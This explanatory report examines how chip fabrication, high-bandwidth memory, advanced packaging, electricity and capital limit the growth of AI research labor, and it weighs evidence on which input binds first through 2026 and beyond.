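# Chip Fabrication, Electricity and Capital as Limits on the Growth of AI Research Labor

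## From chips to researcher-equivalents

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own AI systems for part of their research, mostly to write code and run experiments. To get more of this labor, a company rents or buys more computers and runs more copies of the same system, rather than recruiting and training people. The supply of AI research labor therefore depends on processors, memory chips, electricity and capital. Each of these can grow only so fast, and specialists disagree about which would run short first if AI research labor grew tenfold, a hundredfold or a thousandfold.

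The unit for this labor is the researcher-equivalent, the amount of AI work that replaces one full-time human researcher at equal quality. Running time alone is a poor guide to this amount. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organization as of mid-August, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent running. But people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, so the ratio in researcher-equivalents is presumably a good deal lower. Greater numbers also can't always make up for lower quality. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that standard growth models add all research effort into one sum, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would outdo any star researcher.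 Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research.

### Chips, memory and tokens

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. Well-known designs include Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin series, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, one chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven, and the largest AI projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. Because designs differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would have the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

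Chips are made on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon that are typically 300 mm across (IAPS, *How AI Chips Are Made*). In a factory, or fab, machines build up the circuits of many chips on each wafer, layer by layer. Fabs name each generation of the manufacturing process, or process node, in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that a 3 nm wafer goes through about 70 rounds of printing patterns with light (*Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*). The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) tools, which only the Dutch company ASML makes in volume. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips.

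The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it, hold the model it runs and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most HBM, using separate wafers and fabs from those used for the processor. A further step, advanced packaging, joins the processor and memory on one base. TSMC calls its version CoWoS.

A trained model is a long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, each about a word or less. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the arithmetic for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The rack first processes the whole prompt at once, a step called "prefill", and stores intermediate results in a cache to avoid computing them again. It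 then decodes, producing the answer one token at a time. For each token, it must fetch the cache and all the weights from memory. The weights take up 500 gigabytes, at half a byte each, and the rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so fetching them takes about 0.9 milliseconds. One fetch can serve hundreds of users, so operators process requests in large batches.

Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy and leaves the memory connection mostly idle, while decoding does the reverse. Good scheduling overlaps the two, so a batch takes roughly as long as its arithmetic or its data movement, whichever is longer. Which one is longer depends on the kind of work, and so does the number of tokens a chip can produce. Epoch AI estimated that all the Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens a second if each request carried 8,000 tokens of input.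 The estimate falls to 6 billion at 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical of coding agents, and to 500 million at 128,000. An agent in the middle of a long research task may well have inputs near the long end of this range, because it has to keep its history of code and results in view.

Converting tokens into work requires an exchange rate, and that rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from late 2025, uses two. The first is based on the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second is based on GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person one hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a day's work. OpenAI was then producing an estimated 19 trillion tokens a day, enough for 80 million digital workers at the first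 rate and between 2.4 million and 24 million at the second. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and it covered only tasks that GPT-5 could already do. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also identifies tokens per unit of useful work as a poorly measured variable.

### The identity

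The steps from chip to worker fit into one line:

**Researcher-equivalents = installed computing capacity × share doing research × tokens per unit of computing ÷ tokens per researcher-hour**

If capacity is measured in H100-equivalents and throughput in tokens per H100-equivalent per hour, the result is the number of researchers at work at any moment. Chips run around the clock, so one day of running equals three eight-hour workdays. That factor of three is constant, so it doesn't affect growth rates.

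In late 2025, for example, OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, by Epoch AI's estimate. At 19 trillion tokens a day, each H100-equivalent handled about 1.6 million tokens an hour. If an hour of human work takes between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, each H100-equivalent does the work of 1.6 to 16 people at once, or 5 to 50 eight-hour workdays each day. If OpenAI had given a tenth of this capacity to research, and GPT-5 had been good enough to do it, the company would have had 240,000 to 2.4 million researcher-equivalents.

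Economists who model AI research use the same relation in more compact form. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the number of AI researchers as the quality of the algorithms times the computing power for inference, divided by the computing power that one copy needs. The research share enters as an adjustment to the computing power per copy. Tadepalli multiplies physical inference computing by an efficiency term and measures the product directly in researcher-equivalents. Tadepalli's definition and the identity above both leave out the computing used to train models and run experiments. "Share doing research" means the share of all capacity that runs the AI researchers themselves.

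Because the terms are multiplied together, so are their growth factors (the number by which each term multiplies in a year). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organization Forethought, multiplies 2.5× a year for inference hardware by 10× a year for the efficiency of running models to get an AI population that grows 25× a year. If either factor dropped to 1×, the population would still grow at the rate of the other. Halving the tokens needed for an hour of research would contribute a further factor of 2.

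To compare the physical limits, we can vary installed computing capacity and treat software efficiency separately, since better software doesn't require more wafers or electricity. We hold the research share and the tokens per researcher-hour constant. Holding the tokens constant is a simplification, because harder research probably takes more tokens per hour of human work replaced, better models may take fewer, and nobody has measured the net effect well.

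The share of a company's computing that runs AI researchers cannot rise above 100%, so growth from raising that share is limited. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) describes a scenario in which a leading company runs about a million very fast AI researchers on 6% of its computing. Reassigning the rest of its chips to them would raise its research labor about seventeenfold at most, and the company would have to stop doing everything else. A company's share of the world's computing is limited in the same way. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that the computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic has been growing faster than the world's supply. Within a few years they may hold so much of that supply that their growth depends on how fast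 total production rises.

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed but not memory, although decoding depends mainly on memory. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agent-style inference grew 4.6× in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×. Hardware with a better balance of memory and arithmetic speed can thus produce more tokens per unit of computing with no change in software, so growth in H100-equivalents may understate the growth of research labor.

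### What a gigawatt of chips requires

People in the industry often measure AI capacity in gigawatts. A gigawatt of AI capacity means chips and servers that draw one gigawatt when running, before cooling and conversion losses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the chips Epoch AI had tracked by early 2026 would together draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting servers and buildings. In the March 2026 interview, Patel gave the following bill of materials for one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips.

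| Input | Quantity for one gigawatt |
|---|---|
| 3 nm wafers | about 55,000 |
| 5 nm wafers | about 6,000 |
| Memory (DRAM) wafers | about 170,000 |
| Money | roughly $50 billion |

Rubin was not yet on sale when Patel described it. Nvidia has since begun to ship it, but Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had booked no revenue from Rubin by the fiscal quarter that ended in July 2026. The quantities are round and best read as approximations.

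In the list, memory takes about three times as many wafers as the newest logic. Making the silicon accounts for little of the $50 billion. Epoch AI estimated that the components of all the AI chips from four leading designers in 2025, including processor dies, HBM and packaging, cost roughly $53 billion to produce, close to Patel's price for a single finished gigawatt. The buyer also pays for networking, cooling, power delivery, a building and every supplier's profit margin. Money and chips can therefore run short independently.

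### Binding inputs

Suppose that in some year AI companies could obtain 1.1 million wafers at 3 nm, 2.55 million memory wafers, $1.5 trillion and 25 gigawatts of new electricity supply. (These are invented numbers.) By Patel's quantities the 3 nm wafers would be enough for 20 gigawatts of chips, the memory for 15 and the money for 30. The companies can build 15 gigawatts. Memory is the binding input: its shortage sets total output, and more of any other input adds little. As a formula, with a fixed recipe,

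output = min(supply of input 1 ÷ amount needed per unit, supply of input 2 ÷ amount needed per unit, …)

In this example, another trillion dollars would add no output if it could not buy more memory. Doubling the memory supply would raise output only to 20 gigawatts, not 30, because 3 nm wafers would then be the limit. Showing that an input is scarce and hard to expand therefore does not establish that it binds first, because that also depends on the supply of every other input.

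The input that limits growth today may not be the one that limits it later. According to Epoch AI's study of inference capacity, memory bandwidth was the main constraint on producing tokens in 2026, but the world's total bandwidth was growing 4.1× a year and its arithmetic capacity only 3.4×. If both trends hold, arithmetic will eventually become the constraint, and growth in token production will settle at 3.4× a year. Differences in construction time can also shift the constraint. Patel says a fab takes two to three years to build and a data center less than one, so a shortage of data centers can end well before a shortage of fabs that began at the same time.

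The minimum rule is exact only if inputs must be used in fixed proportions. Engineers can often use more of a plentiful input to reduce the need for a scarce one. Kimi K2.6 stores its cache in compressed form, which roughly quadruples the arithmetic in one part of the model but greatly reduces the data read from memory. Many providers probably also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all in a single pass. This uses idle arithmetic capacity to reduce memory reads, and Epoch AI estimates the gain in total output at 1.6 to 2 times.

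Economists describe how far such trades can go with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It gives the percentage by which users shift the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. A common formula for output from inputs K and L is

Y = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ is the weight on K. As σ approaches zero, the formula turns into the minimum rule. Let both inputs start at 1 with equal weights, and let L grow a hundredfold while K stands still. With σ at 0.5, output rises to 1.98, and no amount of L will ever take it past 2. With σ at 2, the same hundredfold increase raises output about thirtyfold. Below 1 the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one caps the whole; above 1 they are substitutes, and it does not.

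The physical inputs to a data center mostly look like strong complements. Software can reduce the amount of memory needed, but more electricity can't make up for a shortage of wafers. It is much less clear how research labor combines with the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two from 27 yearly observations of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. When they measured raw computing power, σ was 2.58, which implies that labor could replace computing. When they instead counted the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models, σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Because the observations are so few and the estimates conflict, a tenfold increase in researcher-equivalents could lead to anything from a great deal more research progress to very little. The physical limits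 directly constrain the amount of research labor, but they affect progress only through this uncertain relation.

### Limits in different units

Wafer supply is measured in wafers per month or year, memory supply in bits, electricity in watts and finance in dollars. Comparing them requires converting each into the computing capacity it would allow, and the conversion rates change over time. According to Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, Nvidia's B200 chip of 2024 performs about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, an increase of 1.3× a year. Computation per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years, which is also 1.3× a year. A fixed amount of power or money for new chips therefore provides more computing each year.

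Memory requirements per chip can instead rise. A rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips holds 20.7 terabytes of HBM, while a rack with the same number of GB200 chips holds 13.4. Patel's quantities are the inputs for one generation of chips, so forecasts that use them through 2030 assume that later generations will need inputs in similar proportions.

### Yearly sales and the installed stock

Fabs limit how many chips companies can add in a year, but research labor depends on all the chips in operation, including those from earlier years. Annual sales and the total in operation grow at the same rate only if sales have been growing at a steady rate for a long time.

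Epoch AI found that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. If it had always grown at this rate, and all chips ever sold were still running, their total computing power would be 1.67 times that of the chips sold this year (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …). Suppose sales now go flat.

| Year | Sales in the year | Stock at year's end | Growth factor of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
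| Last year of growth | 1 | 1.67 | 2.5× |
| First flat year | 1 | 2.67 | 1.6× |
| Second flat year | 1 | 3.67 | 1.38× |
| Third flat year | 1 | 4.67 | 1.27× |

If the stock of chips has been growing 2.5× a year and annual sales then stop growing, the stock still grows by 60% in the following year and nearly triples in three years. A hard limit on chip production would therefore affect research labor with a delay. But a tenfold increase in the stock would take fifteen years with flat sales, compared with about two and a half years at the earlier growth rate.

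Electricity works differently, because chips need it for as long as they run. If the power available to AI stopped growing, the installed stock of chips, measured in gigawatts, would immediately stop growing too, and operators could add computing only by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. Chip fabs, by contrast, can keep using lithography tools from earlier years, so adding the same number of tools each year still raises wafer output, and the stock of chips grows faster still.

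Assuming that no chip ever retires makes little difference over three years but is misleading over fifteen. In calculating costs, Patel writes a chip off after five years. If every chip stopped working at that age and sales stayed flat, the stock would level off at five years' worth of production, about three times its starting level, and never reach ten times that level. Chips may stay in use longer when computing is scarce. Patel reported in March 2026 that some AI companies had signed two- to three-year contracts for H100 chips, by then well into their working lives, at up to $2.40 an hour. Deploying those chips over five years costs about $1.40 an hour. At such prices, owners have a strong incentive to keep old chips running unless the electricity could power newer ones.

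## How fast AI computing has grown and what was scarce each year

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown 3.3× a year since 2022, with a 90% interval from 2.7× to 4.1×. In October 2026 it estimated the growth at 2.5× a year since 2024. Between those estimates, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported that the installed stock, meaning all chips sold so far, had tripled during 2025. The three figures are compatible because they cover different periods and the third measures the stock rather than sales.

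The 3.3× figure comes from a single trend line through the whole period, including 2023, when quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold as Nvidia's H100 reached buyers just after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. One year at 6× and two at 2.5× average out at 3.3× a year. The trend may also be slightly too high because Epoch AI's data on AMD, Huawei and Amazon begin only in 2024. Epoch AI expected this gap to matter little, since it put these companies at under a tenth of production in early 2024. But the estimates in its own table add up to about 25% of the computing power sold then, so adding these companies partway through probably overstates growth somewhat.

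The stock of computing can grow faster than annual sales for a while after a surge. By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. If the stock tripled that year, about 13 million of those were new. Epoch AI estimates that additions in 2025 were 2.7 times those in 2024, which leaves about 5 million for 2024 and fewer than 2 million for all earlier years. If additions grow 2.5× again in 2026, the stock will end the year about 2.7 times as large as it began. Research labor depends on the stock, so any future limit would have to slow growth from its current pace of roughly 2.5× to 2.7× a year.

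| What is measured | Period | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold per quarter | 2022 to late 2025 | 3.3× |
| Computing power sold per quarter | 2023 only | about 6× |
| Computing power sold per quarter | 2024 to mid-2026 | about 2.5× |
| Installed stock, all tracked chips | 2025 | about 3× |
| Installed stock, Nvidia only | from 2019, in an earlier count | 2.3× |
| Largest single data center | from August 2024 | 3.3× |

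The last row shows the record for the largest AI data center, not a global total. Epoch AI found that this record doubles every seven months, which mostly reflects how companies concentrate their chips.

Growth is clearly slower than in 2023, but it is much less certain that it has kept slowing since then. Epoch AI saw some evidence of a further slowdown after 2024, but it was not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Product cycles can change the quarterly numbers a lot. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026 while shipping only about 65% more chips. 2023 also looks like the exception in the longer record, since Epoch AI had found that the computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3× a year since 2019.

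Measurement error makes a small slowdown hard to detect. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database span a factor of about two. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon. When a company's fiscal quarters don't match the calendar, Epoch AI assumes constant sales within each period, which makes it harder to tell when growth changed. Confirming a fall in growth from 2.5× to 2.2× a year would probably take several more quarters.

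### How to tell which input binds

A growth rate doesn't reveal what held it down. For that, analysts have to look at how markets for the separate inputs behave.

When buyers can't get enough of an input, they bid up its price. Some prices for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, rose over 600% in 2025, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the think tank CNAS. But sellers often ration instead of charging more. TSMC reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple even when that means accepting lower prices, so wafer prices don't fully reflect how many more wafers AI companies would buy. AI companies also ration what they sell. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the policy researcher Lennart Heim says that they currently prefer usage limits to higher prices.

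The rent on an old chip is a better gauge of scarcity, though only for computing as a whole. Computation per dollar improves about 1.3× a year, so the rent on an H100 should fall by nearly a quarter each year as better chips arrive. If it rises, demand has grown faster than the combined supply of chips, buildings and power. The rent doesn't show which of these is scarce, since a rented H100 comes installed and powered. Estimates of the rent also differ. In mid-October 2026, actual transactions averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). An average can also change just because the mix of sellers has changed. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighting that limits this effect, but simpler trackers take the median of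 that month's advertised prices.

Long waits and full order books show that sellers can't keep up with orders, but orders can overstate demand. In the chip shortage that followed the COVID-19 pandemic, customers placed duplicate orders to be sure of getting supply. Manufacturers expanded to meet these orders and ended up with excess capacity and large losses. Backlogs of planned data centers are even harder to interpret. FXStreet (2026) reported in September that only 8% of the capacity announced over two and a half years was running, and blamed the wait for transformers. But announcing a data center commits a company to little, and some of these projects may never have had a customer or financing.

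Idle chips show that chips aren't the binding input only if they are idle because no site has power for them. Some chips will always be waiting when sales grow this fast. If sales grow 2.5× a year and chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, about a fifth of all chips ever sold would not yet be running, even with no shortage. Epoch AI assumes this lag in estimating that 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025. With a lag of two quarters, the figure would be 12 million. Power can also be short without a visible stock of idle chips. CNAS points out that a company that expects to lack power will order fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand.

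Economic theory also predicts that whoever owns the binding input will earn unusual profits. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), HBM rises from about half of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to two-thirds at the end of 2025. Part of that rise comes from putting more memory on each chip, since Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM and the older H200 carries 141. The cost figures also don't show how much profit memory makers earn. Even high profits wouldn't prove a shortage, because a company with few competitors can earn them in a slack market, as TSMC would.

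Perhaps the most useful indicator is the share of an input that AI already uses. While that share is small, AI companies can grow by outbidding other users. Once it nears 100%, they have to wait for new factories. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of leading-edge logic production. These shares are approximate because they depend on estimates of chip sales, die sizes and the proportion of working chips per wafer. For HBM in 2025, Epoch AI's estimates even give about a 5% probability that use exceeded total supply, which is impossible.

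Executives often comment on what is scarce, but their statements call for some caution because each tends to see the shortage closest to their own business. On March 24, 2026, an OpenAI executive named memory as the bottleneck, while a Broadcom executive named TSMC's capacity. Both may have been correct, since the shortage that limits a company depends on the contracts it has already signed.

### From packaging to wafers

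Advanced packaging limited AI chip production in 2023, according to CNAS. TSMC quickly expanded its CoWoS packaging lines. Epoch AI estimates their capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. But the four large designers were still using nearly all of it in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that their share then fell to 80–85%. The minimum rule predicts such a surplus once something else limits chip production. The packaging shortage never fully ended, though, and analysts reportedly cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because of it.

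CNAS also names power for data centers as the most common constraint on AI companies in 2024 and 2025, a period that overlaps with the packaging shortage. The two shortages could both have existed if packaging limited global chip production while some buyers lacked the power to run their share of the chips. Microsoft still described energy as its main concern in late 2025.

Rents suggest that there was no general shortage of powered chips. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, reports that one index of H100 rents fell 23%, from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025, somewhat more than the arrival of better hardware would explain. If installed and powered chips had been very scarce, their rents should have held up. The cloud company CoreWeave also cut the time from delivery of its hardware to paid use from about three months in May 2025 to weeks by the end of the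 year. Companies that needed very large new sites may well have struggled to find power, but the evidence that power limited the world total of AI computing in those years is fairly thin.

The evidence that memory was scarce is better, because several signs agree. The four designers' share of HBM jumped in the first quarter of 2025, and by the second half of the year they consumed nearly all of it. They would probably have hit this limit sooner if US export controls had not removed a major buyer. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before the restrictions closed that market. All three large suppliers have since effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines. They would have little reason to do so if they could get enough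 memory by paying a higher price.

In 2026 the newest logic wafers became scarce as well. TSMC's 3 nm lines ran at around 70% of capacity in early 2025 and have run near or above 100% since late 2025, partly because TSMC has postponed maintenance. In January 2026 its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that TSMC's wafers, not power, were the bottleneck. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. In March, when sales of the H200 to China stalled, Nvidia moved the TSMC capacity it had reserved for that chip to Rubin, which suggests it had no spare wafers.

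The 12% share is an average over all production at 3 to 5 nm, so wafers could still be short at 3 nm. Most AI chips sold in 2025 used the older processes in that range, but Rubin and Google's newest TPU need 3 nm, where phone makers also want capacity. At the end of 2025, AI companies could still get more logic chips made, but they were using up the spare capacity. In May 2026, CNAS judged both memory and logic supply to be particularly tight. The evidence up to then suggests that memory was the tighter limit in 2025, but for 2026 the two are too close to rank with confidence.

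### The market in late 2026

Rents suggest that computing was still scarce at the end of November 2026. They had turned upward early in the year, when SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rents. IntuitionLabs' comparison of price lists found that between August and October, Amazon's price for reserved H100s rose from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour, and that of the smaller provider Runpod from $3.29 to $3.99. If the June 2025 rent of $2.36 had declined at the normal pace of hardware improvement, it would have reached about $1.66 by October 2026. Actual transactions averaged $2.74. The $2.36 and $2.74 figures come from different indexes, but differences in method are unlikely to explain a gap of over a dollar between the projected and actual rents. In the last week of November, rents rose again for the H100, H200 and newer B200 but fell 5.7% for the B300, according to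 EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

During the shortage, rents have risen mainly for newer chips. Sarı found in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* that the median advertised rent for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026. The median for chips from 2020 to 2023, a group that includes the H100, rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and for older chips it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. These medians partly reflect changes in which models were listed. Still, customers evidently care which chips supply their computing power, a difference that a count in H100-equivalents ignores.

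These prices cannshow whether memory or 3 nm wafers were scarcer in late 2026. The spring forecasts differ mainly in how long each shortage would last. Wei told investors in April that supply would not meet demand until 2027. Epoch AI reported that memory would probably stay short through 2027, and SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030. In its November overview, Epoch AI still said chip supply was not keeping pace with demand.

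### Supply against demand for tokens

It is harder to say how far demand exceeds supply. In May 2026 Epoch AI compared the 3.4× yearly growth in the world's capacity to produce tokens, for a model of fixed size, with several rough indicators of demand. The two that included a growth rate had both grown by around 10× in a year. Google reported processing about 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, and the newsletter Exponential View estimated the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second.

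Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens software engineers might want. Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers up to $300 of tokens a day, which buys between 5 million and 25 million output tokens, depending on the model. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 1 million output tokens per person per day, assuming 25 input tokens for each output token. The world has some 30 million software engineers, and about 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If that share of engineers used AI as heavily as people at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Nvidia's Blackwell chips could meet even the upper figure if the requests were short, but not if they were very long. This calculation estimates demand at one moment, not its growth, so the figure of 10× a year depends entirely on the counts from Google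 and Exponential View.

Those counts are a poor measure of demand. They combine input tokens with output tokens, which take more computing to process. Nobody outside the companies knows which models produced them, and a token from a small model summarizing search results takes far less computing than one from a leading model writing code. Prices also fell during the period, so some of the growth came from uses that were not worth paying for a year earlier.

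Both counts also include only tokens that companies delivered, which can't exceed capacity. If tokens grew 10× while hardware capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4×, the remaining factor of about 3 must have come from smaller models, more efficient software, a shift toward input tokens, which take less compute, or chips that had been idle. The gap between the two rates therefore doesn't measure unmet demand. Unmet demand would show up in chip rental prices, usage limits and waiting lists, which do point to a shortage but don't show how large it is.

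Token counts are hard to interpret without prices. Paid use of large models rose 79% from October to November 2026, but the average price per token fell 39%, so spending rose only 8%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). If those rates held for a year, token use would grow about a thousandfold, while spending would grow by a factor of 2.5, roughly as fast as the supply of computing has been growing. But spending had risen 40% in October, so one month's figures don't establish a trend.

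## The case that logic chip fabrication binds first

Analysts at SemiAnalysis argue that processors will limit AI computing through 2030, because fabs, which take two to three years to build, are the slowest part of the supply chain to expand. Data centers take much less time, and Patel says Amazon has finished some in as little as eight months. He also says that Google asked TSMC for more chips in late 2025 and could get perhaps 5–10% more for 2026. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that a new process node takes more than five years, which includes developing the technology, preparing the capacity and reaching high volume.

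Slow construction makes chips scarce only if chipmakers also plan for too little demand. If TSMC had foreseen today's demand in 2023, the fabs needed to meet it would be open by now. Patel argues that chipmakers keep planning for too little because each company in the supply chain trims the forecast it receives. Nvidia prepares for somewhat less than OpenAI and Anthropic want, and its suppliers prepare for less than Nvidia does, sometimes only half as much. Until recently, AI companies got many of their extra chips by taking wafers from phone and PC makers, and the argument also depends on those wafers running out.

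### The shortage at 3 nm

TSMC started selling 3 nm wafers in 2023, mostly for phones and PCs. AI chips stayed on older processes, such as the 5 nm variant that Nvidia's Blackwell still uses. Then nearly all the main AI designs moved to 3 nm at about the same time. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) lists Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and v8, Amazon's Trainium3, AMD's MI350X and Meta's MTIA. The CPUs and network switches in Nvidia's new racks need 3 nm wafers too.

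TSMC did not have room for enough additional chipmaking tools. These tools stand in cleanrooms, which are large halls with filtered air, and TSMC has to build more cleanrooms before it can install more tools. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for the next two years. In the meantime, TSMC is moving some process steps to other fabs and converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm work.

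TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it has reached its target, but it has made an exception for 3 nm. According to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's October earnings call, new 3 nm fabs will start volume production in Tainan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027 and in Japan in 2028. TSMC has also added another Tainan fab for the first half of 2028. Only the first Tainan fab and the Arizona fab can add output in 2027, and neither will run for the full year.

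The size of the shortage is unclear. An analyst on the July call suggested that demand at 3 nm and below was 30–50% above what TSMC could supply. Wei called the gap "very big" but gave no number. 郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that Wei couldn't say in October whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded.

### Taking wafers from phones

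Epoch AI estimates that the four main designers received only about 11% of leading-edge wafers over 2024 and 2025. In principle, they could have obtained nine times as many just by displacing every other customer.

The move to 3 nm is using up the room to shift wafers from other products to AI. Chiam and colleagues model AI's share of TSMC's 3 nm output at just under 60% in 2026 and 86% in 2027. An increase from 60% to 86% gives AI companies 43% more wafers even if TSMC adds no capacity. Going from 86% to 100% would add only another 16%, and after that AI's supply could grow only as fast as TSMC's output.

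The jump from 11% to 60% overstates the change because the two figures measure different things. Epoch AI counted only AI chips, as a share of all leading-edge production. SemiAnalysis includes the CPUs and networking chips that go into AI data centers but counts only 3 nm wafers, so some headroom remains at other nodes. Phone makers are moving to TSMC's new 2 nm process, which frees 3 nm wafers for AI, and AI designers can later compete for 2 nm as well. AMD already plans to use it for the compute dies of its MI400. There is less headroom at 5 nm than there seems to be, because TSMC is converting some of those tools to 3 nm.

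Chiam and colleagues estimate that phone chips account for about 437,000 of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026, and that shifting 5% of these to AI would be enough for roughly 0.1 million more Rubin chips or 0.3 million more of Google's TPU v7. Shifting 25% would yield about 0.7 million Rubins or 1.5 million TPUs, provided the memory and packaging were available. At Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, 25% of the phone wafers would supply about 2 gigawatts and all 437,000 about 8. Patel expects some 20 gigawatts of new data center capacity in the United States in 2026, so shifting every 3 nm phone wafer to AI would be a one-time addition of about 40%.

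Some of this shift is likely to happen without any bidding, because expensive memory raises phone prices and people then buy fewer phones. Chiam and colleagues already saw signs in March that orders would fall by more than a tenth. But phones still made up 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and phone revenue had grown 10% from the previous quarter. Patel's claim in the March interview that no more capacity could be taken from phones and PCs was therefore too strong, and it also conflicts with SemiAnalysis's own forecast for 2027.

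TSMC may not let AI's share reach 100%. According to Patel, it prefers to supply wafers to CPU makers before AI chip designers because it considers the CPU makers' business steadier. AI's share will probably level off before that point, so the headroom will run out sooner.

### Advanced packaging

By March 2026 SemiAnalysis thought the packaging shortage was easing. Chiam and colleagues write that TSMC sizes its CoWoS lines to fit the expected supply of 3 nm wafers, since extra packaging capacity would be useless without dies to package. Customers also have alternatives to TSMC's packaging. Nvidia used the packaging company Amkor for H200 chips meant for China, and Amazon and Google have adopted Intel's EMIB packaging for some of their chips.

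Four months later, however, Wei said TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth. He welcomed Intel's competing product because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. His reason would make little sense if TSMC had no wafers left to sell, which suggests that packaging, rather than silicon, was the binding input for at least some customers in mid-2026.

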